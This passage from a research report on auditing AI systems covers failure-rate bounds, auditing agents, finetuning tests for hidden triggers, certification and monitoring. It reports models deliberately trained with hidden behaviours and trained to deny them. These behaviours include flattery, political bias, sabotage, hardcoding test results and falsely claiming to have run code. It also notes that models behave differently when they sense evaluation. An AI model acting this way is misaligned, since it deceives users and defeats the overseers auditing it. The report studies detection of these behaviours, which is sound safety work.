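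Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with the same theory. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method works for forecasting results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting them for new requests.

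### Agents that look for hidden behaviours

An auditing agent is a language model that questions the system under audit, forms hypotheses and tests them. Its questions do not come from a fixed distribution, so finding no failures does not give a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, as it would with random probes. Researchers instead measure how well an agent searches by training models to have known hidden behaviours and counting how many the agent finds. In an early version of this test, run by Anthropic in 2025, four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it.

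*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

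The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if a language-model judge found that any guess described the hidden behaviour. The table gives success rates for some of the tools, each added to ordinary chat.

| Added tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
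|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues text outside the chat format; another model writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes messages as if it were the user; another model writes varied prompts | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the target's answer; another model writes varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools, without the other model's prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
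| Records of an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools sent the target a wide range of prompts that the agent had not written. The same techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to write the prompts. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

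Having the target generate user messages was especially useful for auditing the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. In ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered this behaviour because it rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, its training led it to produce users who said they worked there, which showed the agent what condition to test. The agent then compared how the target responded to users from different companies and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

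Extra information sometimes made the agent worse at finding faults. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. With records of the standard audit, the agent found that models defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the models' excessive concern for animals in only 37, down from 60, because it relied on the records and did less testing of its own.

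The way the models were trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles future models with real hidden behaviours. Such narrow training can leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that arises on its own.

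Repeating the audit may not make up for a low success rate, because some behaviours are much harder for the agent to find than others. If runs succeeded independently 35.5% of the time, 16 runs would find the behaviour at least once in 99.9% of cases. But in one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 ordinary runs. Sixteen runs also produce 160 guesses, and in a real audit nobody would know which of them were right.

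The hard part is often thinking of the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. One tool showed the agent that the model's internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for this cheating. The enumeration learner avoids this failure because the true rule is on its list from the start, whereas an agent has to come up with the rule itself.

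### Testing for a behaviour without knowing its trigger

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require the auditor to find the trigger. The auditor briefly trains the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small random share of its trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. Because some behaviours are easier to learn than others, the auditor divides the result by the result from training all the parameters, then compares this ratio with those for other models or other behaviours.

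The researchers first trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. Each had a matching control model that always behaved well. Ten prompting methods meant to reveal the hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these models from the controls. When the researchers then trained 5% of the parameters, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did. In a harder version without controls, this method matched four of the five models to the right behaviour.

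They then tested AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Before applying their method, they screened 13 models against preregistered criteria. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower confidence limit for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, and the method distinguished all seven from the original.

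The screening was reasonable, since a model that hardly shows its planted behaviour even when triggered is a poor test case. Setting the criteria in advance also kept the researchers from dropping models on which the method had failed. But the result covers only behaviours that are obvious once triggered. The six excluded models include those meant to flatter users, to promote themselves and to favour Russia. Auditors may need the most help with subtle behaviours like these.

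The method also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tends to claim that it has run code when it has not. After training on 5% of the parameters, the Qwen model made 64% as many of these false claims as it did after full training. It showed neither angry outbursts nor recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviours for which an earlier large-scale search had found no trigger.

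An auditor who uses this method needs to suspect the right kind of behaviour but doesn't need to know when it occurs. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly. For the model biased against AI regulation, for instance, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety reviews and urged rapid deployment. The share of parameters trained matters, because training too few teaches the models nothing and training too many removes the difference between them. The most informative share varied between experiments, so an auditor would need to choose one in advance or correct for trying several. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there. The method also doesn't identify the trigger, so a positive result doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in use.

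### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose an auditing method found every behaviour in AuditBench. The zero-failure bound then applies to the method itself, with each planted behaviour as a probe and each missed behaviour as a failure. If the 14 behaviours were independent draws from the behaviours that matter, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence would be

1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 19%.

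Counting all 56 models as independent would give an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate, and counting all 896 runs with one set of tools would give 0.3%. Both figures are too low, because a method that recognises flattery in one model is likely to recognise it in the other three versions. If results for the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would count as about 22 independent ones, and the limit would be about 13%. To show a miss rate of at most 1%, researchers would need to plant 299 independent behaviours, and the method would have to find them all.

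Smaller tests prove less. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent had identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With so few models, the results are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to overt sabotage. AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent may make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

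The scores so far are also well below perfect. Suppose an auditor gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and uses a yes-or-no audit that never flags a harmless model. If the audit catches 58% of hidden behaviours, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest group, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

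Even the 19% limit assumes that the planted behaviours were drawn at random from the ones that matter, but researchers chose them. This is another exposure assumption, about kinds of behaviour instead of inputs. Testing on behaviours that arose by themselves, as Kane and colleagues did, avoids some of the artificiality. But researchers can only use natural behaviours that someone has already discovered, and these are probably easier to find than the rest. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench include nothing like the models' behaviour in the later cybersecurity incidents, so a perfect score would not have shown that an auditor could find that behaviour in advance.

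## Choosing a standard, wording the finding and keeping it current

No search method reliably finds every kind of failure, so an audit normally ends with some inputs and behaviours unexplored. The auditor then has to decide what to conclude from the record, and that depends partly on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

A small failure rate can still mean a lot of failures. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman repeated in September that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. If each of them sent one request and the model failed on 0.1% of those requests, there would be 1.2 million failures a week. To show with 95% confidence that the average is at most one failure a week, an auditor would need about 3.6 billion random probes with no failures. By the rule of three, showing at that confidence level that a deployment has at most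 one expected failure always takes about three times as many probes as the deployment has requests.

### From the claim and the stakes to a standard

Whether 1.2 million failures are tolerable depends on whether a failure is a clumsy translation or working instructions for a weapon. An auditor can choose a standard as follows:

1. Define the misbehaviour X and the unit for counting it, and estimate how many units the system will handle before the next audit. Multiply that number by the tolerated rate ε.
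2. If that many failures would be acceptable, a rate bound is enough. The auditor must be able to draw inputs as users will send them, or at least limit how much more common any input will be in use than in the tests.
3. If a single failure would be too many, look for a restricted hypothesis class that someone can defend on grounds other than the clean record. If outputs are also repeatable, the auditor can cover every rule in the class and report a conclusive finding.
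4. If no such class is available, offer a conjecture that later probes may overturn. The decision to release then has to rest on something besides the audit, such as withholding the permissions that a serious failure would require.

A single coding agent can call for all three kinds of finding. A rate bound is enough for badly formatted code. To keep the agent from deleting a customer's database, the developer might let it run only forty fixed commands. The auditor can then check that none of them deletes data, whatever the model outputs. But if the worry is that the agent plants security holes when it works for one particular client, nobody can list the possible triggers, so the auditor can offer only a conjecture.

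### The case for certified failure rates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that regulators should certify AI systems by their failure rates, as aviation authorities do. A critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, but the EU's AI Act and the main American and Chinese frameworks give no number for acceptable risk.

Under the proposed procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then has to show by testing that the system's failure rate stays below the limit.

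For the second stage, they use two existing tools called RoMA and gRoMA. Applied to an image classifier, the tools work like this:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly, and make many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidences follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would be confident enough to count as a failure.
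4. Average the results over many images, and add a margin from Hoeffding's bound.

The third step extrapolates from near misses, so the tools can estimate a failure rate from a sample that contains no failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit when the alterations are typing errors in text given to a language model, and that without that fit there is no formal guarantee. They also acknowledge that the sample can miss a narrow group of catastrophic inputs, and that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks and becomes invalid if conditions of use move outside the tested range.

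The main example, an automatic braking system, is an illustration and not a test of a real product. It uses the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, and the method seems weakest at rates that low. Hoeffding's bound needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would take 73 years at a billion images a second. The tools also measure failures per altered image, not per hour, and they leave out images that the system gets wrong before any alteration. In one check on text, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer even though the bell curve didn't fit. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of 5%, but the error is more than a million times as large as a rate of one in a billion.

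These problems lie more in the tools and the chosen limit than in the two-stage procedure. For a limit of 0.1%, a developer could use the exact bound with 2,995 clean probes instead of the bell curve. It would still help if an authority publicly fixed the limit beforehand, because a developer who has already seen the results can choose a limit the system meets.

The procedure also depends on knowing how often each condition, such as glare or a scratched lens, occurs in deployment. Levy and Perl weight the failure rate in each condition by that frequency and add up the results. If a system fails half the time in a condition that the regulator expects on 0.1% of occasions, that condition adds 0.05 percentage points to the total. If it actually occurs on 10% of occasions, it adds 5 points, and no amount of testing under that condition would reveal the mistake.

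### Those who want more than a certificate

Srivastava concludes from his bounds on hidden triggers that worst-case assurance needs safeguards beyond black-box testing. He lists constraints built into a system's design, guarantees from training, methods for interpreting its internals, and monitoring in deployment. Levy and Perl would not dispute the mathematics, since their certificate explicitly excludes inputs outside the tested range. The important disagreement is whether anyone can specify the right range.

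A certified rate is much better evidence about a braking camera than about a general-purpose assistant. Engineers can describe much about the camera's roads, weather and lenses, but nobody can list the situations the assistant will meet. The assistant may also respond to being tested. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

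OpenAI has tried to narrow this gap with *deployment simulation*, which replays past conversations with real users but has a new model write the replies. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this largely reduces the coverage problem to simulating enough conversations and detecting misbehaviour in them reliably enough. The paper also reports a study of GPT-5.4 that examined categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts.

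This is good evidence that representative inputs are better than difficult ones for forecasting common failures. But predicting whether a rate will rise is easier than bounding it, and past conversations cannot include uses that only the new model makes possible. OpenAI itself considers targeted tests better for failures that are rare but severe.

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's conversations. OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, is a useful but rough substitute, even though its conversations are two to three years older than the usage being predicted. The predictions were least accurate where usage had changed most, especially for technical tasks and agents.

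Philosophers such as Lin, who treat convergence to the truth as the aim of inquiry, would judge both certificates and simulations by whether the auditor's method would eventually correct its mistakes if the auditor kept using it. This test gives a regulator no basis for approving a system on a particular date, but it does count against the common practice of running the same tests on every new version. An auditor who reruns the same 3,000 prompts for ten years will never find a trigger outside them, but might find one by continually adding new kinds of input. Convergence is therefore a reasonable standard for a long programme of audits, while a single report that has to support a decision needs a bound or a proof.

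### Wording the finding

Published guidance gives auditors limited help with wording their findings. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations, does not cover how to interpret results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or misstate the uncertainty.

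Suppose that an auditor has examined version 4.2 of a coding agent, and that X means using a credential that belongs to someone else. A finding that meets the PAC standard could read:

> On requests like those customers sent in October 2026, Agent 4.2 does X at most 0.1% of the time (ε = 0.1%, δ = 5%). The auditor drew m = 2,995 requests independently from that month's log and ran each once, with the settings customers use. People checked every action and found no instance of X. The auditor chose the claim before seeing any results, so the bound needs no hypothesis class. The audit did not cover deliberate attacks, later changes in what customers ask for, or differences between the agent's behaviour in tests and in real use.

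If the auditor can defend a limit on how complicated the trigger is, a conclusive finding is possible. With the covering set from the twenty-feature example, it could read:

> Agent 4.2 never does X on any combination of the 20 listed features, provided that X depends on at most twelve of them. The hypothesis class contains every such rule. The auditor tried all m = 54,264 inputs with exactly 5 or exactly 14 features present, and none led to X. If outputs are repeatable and the verdicts are correct, the finding holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0 for every distribution over combinations of the 20 features. The audit did not cover unlisted features or triggers that depend on more than twelve features.

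When the auditor has only identification in the limit to rely on, the finding has to be a conjecture:

> The auditor currently conjectures that Agent 4.2 does X exactly when its own credential has failed and a colleague's is available. This rule fits all m = 4,000 probes, 31 of which led to X. The hypothesis class contains every rule made of finitely many conditions that a program can check in time proportional to the length of the input. People and an auditing agent chose the probes, so there is no test distribution, and the auditor states no ε or δ. A single contrary result would refute the conjecture. If the true rule is in the class, probing that eventually reached every input would find it, but the auditor can't say when. The audit has so far covered only English sessions shorter than an hour.

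A press release based on the first finding might read: "Extensive testing confirms that our agent does not misuse credentials." This omits the version number, the source of the requests and how many there were, and it turns a rate into "never". A correct version would be: "Agent 4.2 did not use anyone else's credential in any of 2,995 randomly chosen customer requests from October, so we can say with 95% confidence that it does this on at most 0.1% of such requests."

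The finding also has to define X precisely enough for different judges to apply it the same way. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies what happens when the instructions to a language-model judge allow more than one reading. If a judge has to label comments "toxic" or "safe", and the instructions don't mention sarcasm, "That was a brilliant move, genius" could get either label. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't reveal which reading the instructions' author intended.

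Anahtarci measures this as the share A of inputs for which the judge gives at least two labels a substantial probability. No method that learns only from the judge's labels can guarantee an error rate below A/2 across all the labellings that the judge treats as possible, because two of those labellings disagree on every one of these inputs, and any answer is wrong under at least one of them.

In a test with a small open model as the judge, 29 of 100 inputs were ambiguous when "substantial" meant a probability of at least 20%. After allowing for sampling error, this gave a minimum error of 8.4% with 90% confidence. A reworded instruction gave a minimum of zero, but only because the model then put almost all its probability on one label. Anahtarci warns that a result of zero doesn't show that a task is unambiguous or that a system is safe. The positive result is also limited. The labellings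 need not match any sensible reading of the instructions, and an attempt to extend the result to two written-out readings failed. An auditor who uses a language-model judge should therefore report the version and exact instructions of both the judge and the system.

### When the system changes

All these findings are about one fixed system, but developers update their models often, and an update can improve some behaviours while making others worse. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than its predecessor in five of OpenAI's eight production safety categories, but was also more successful at writing working cyberattacks.

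Under Gold's standard, results recorded before an update can permanently prevent the learner from reaching the correct rule. The enumeration learner conjectures only rules that fit its whole record. If the update changed the system's behaviour on even one recorded input, the new true rule conflicts with the old entry, and the learner will never conjecture it. The auditor therefore has to start a new record for each version, although the old failures are still a good guide to which inputs to try first.

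A PAC guarantee doesn't carry over to a new version either, and proving that nothing important has changed takes at least as many requests as a new audit. If Agent 4.2 fails on at most 0.1% of requests, and version 4.3 gets a different verdict on at most a share d of them, then version 4.3 fails on at most 0.1% + d. Showing that d is at most 0.1% takes 2,995 fresh requests on which the verdicts all agree. This gives the auditor a limit of 0.2% with a 10% allowed chance of error, whereas using the same requests to audit version 4.3 directly would give a limit of 0.1% with a 5% allowed chance of error.

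Detecting a large change can be much cheaper. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to a certified model and its current version, and score each answer for some behaviour, such as how toxic it is. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier prompts, then bets on how the two scores will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

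(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / eˢ,

where b and b′ are the scores of the old and new versions, and s is the amount of change that the auditor tolerates. If the real change is within s, the top line averages at most 1 + s, which is never more than eˢ, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 5%, the auditor can check after every prompt and announce a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the wealth grows by 3% per prompt, this takes 102 prompts.

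The researchers removed the safety training from three small open models in stages and tested for any change in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. The test also detected changes after training on unrelated tasks. One version trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

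Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as hidden triggers. Because φ lies between −½ and ½, one prompt can't quite double the wealth, so the auditor needs at least five changed answers to reach 20. If an update introduced the trigger from the twenty-feature example, getting those five answers would take more than 20,000 uniform random prompts on average. So although an alarm is good evidence of a change, its absence isn't evidence that a rare behaviour has stayed the same.

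In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study which updates a developer could make without changing an audited property, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The developer tells the auditor which class of models the replacement will come from, and the auditor looks for members of that class with the same difference as the current model. A *weak* audit finds one such model, and a *strong* audit finds them all.

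For a finite class F, the number of labelled examples needed for a weak audit is on the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8|F|/δ),

where ε here is the tolerated error in the difference. With 1,000 candidate models, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, this is about 86,000. If the class has infinite VC dimension, neither kind of audit is possible. In experiments that replaced a simple model with more complex ones, 1,000 examples gave errors of 2.3 percentage points on a dataset about criminal defendants and 0.8 on one about students.

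This could save a developer from repeating the whole audit after every planned update, but only for the property the auditor measured. Two models with the same difference between groups can treat individuals very differently. Ajarra and Basu also leave language models to future work.

For language models, the safest policy at present is to treat a finding as expired whenever the system changes. Anahtarci requires a new audit after a model update, a change of temperature or an edit to the prompt. Levy and Perl require recertification after any material update and whenever the range of uses changes. A finding can thus expire without any change to the model if new customers start using it for something else.

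### Monitoring as a continued audit

After release, every request can serve as a test, and the requests come from the deployment distribution. Monitoring therefore avoids much of the exposure problem that limits tests before release. But the auditor learns about a failure only after it has happened and somebody has noticed it.

Suppose a model fails on one request in a million and receives 1.2 billion requests a week. The first failure comes after about eight minutes on average. If users report one failure in a hundred, the first report comes after about 100 failures, or about fourteen hours. If the developer then needs a week to fix the problem, there will be about 1,200 more failures. A lower failure rate would delay the first report, but there would still be about 100 failures by then on average, because that number depends only on the share of failures that users report.

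Monitoring works well for failures that are easy to notice and reverse. A user who gets a badly formatted table can see the problem and ask again. If an agent plants a subtle security hole, nobody may notice for years, and someone may do damage with a leaked credential before anyone can cancel it. For failures like these, the evidence has to come before release, or the system has to lack the means to cause them.

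Some monitors can act before a failure occurs. In the braking example, Levy and Perl suggest one that detects conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, and switches the car to a manoeuvre that minimises risk. This works only if engineers know which conditions to monitor.

User reports alone can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. A developer can instead have people review a random sample of all requests, including those that drew no complaint. If reviewers check 2,995 random requests from a week and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the week's failure rate was at most 0.1%. To be 95% confident that all 52 such statements in a year are true, they would need to check 6,944 requests a week.
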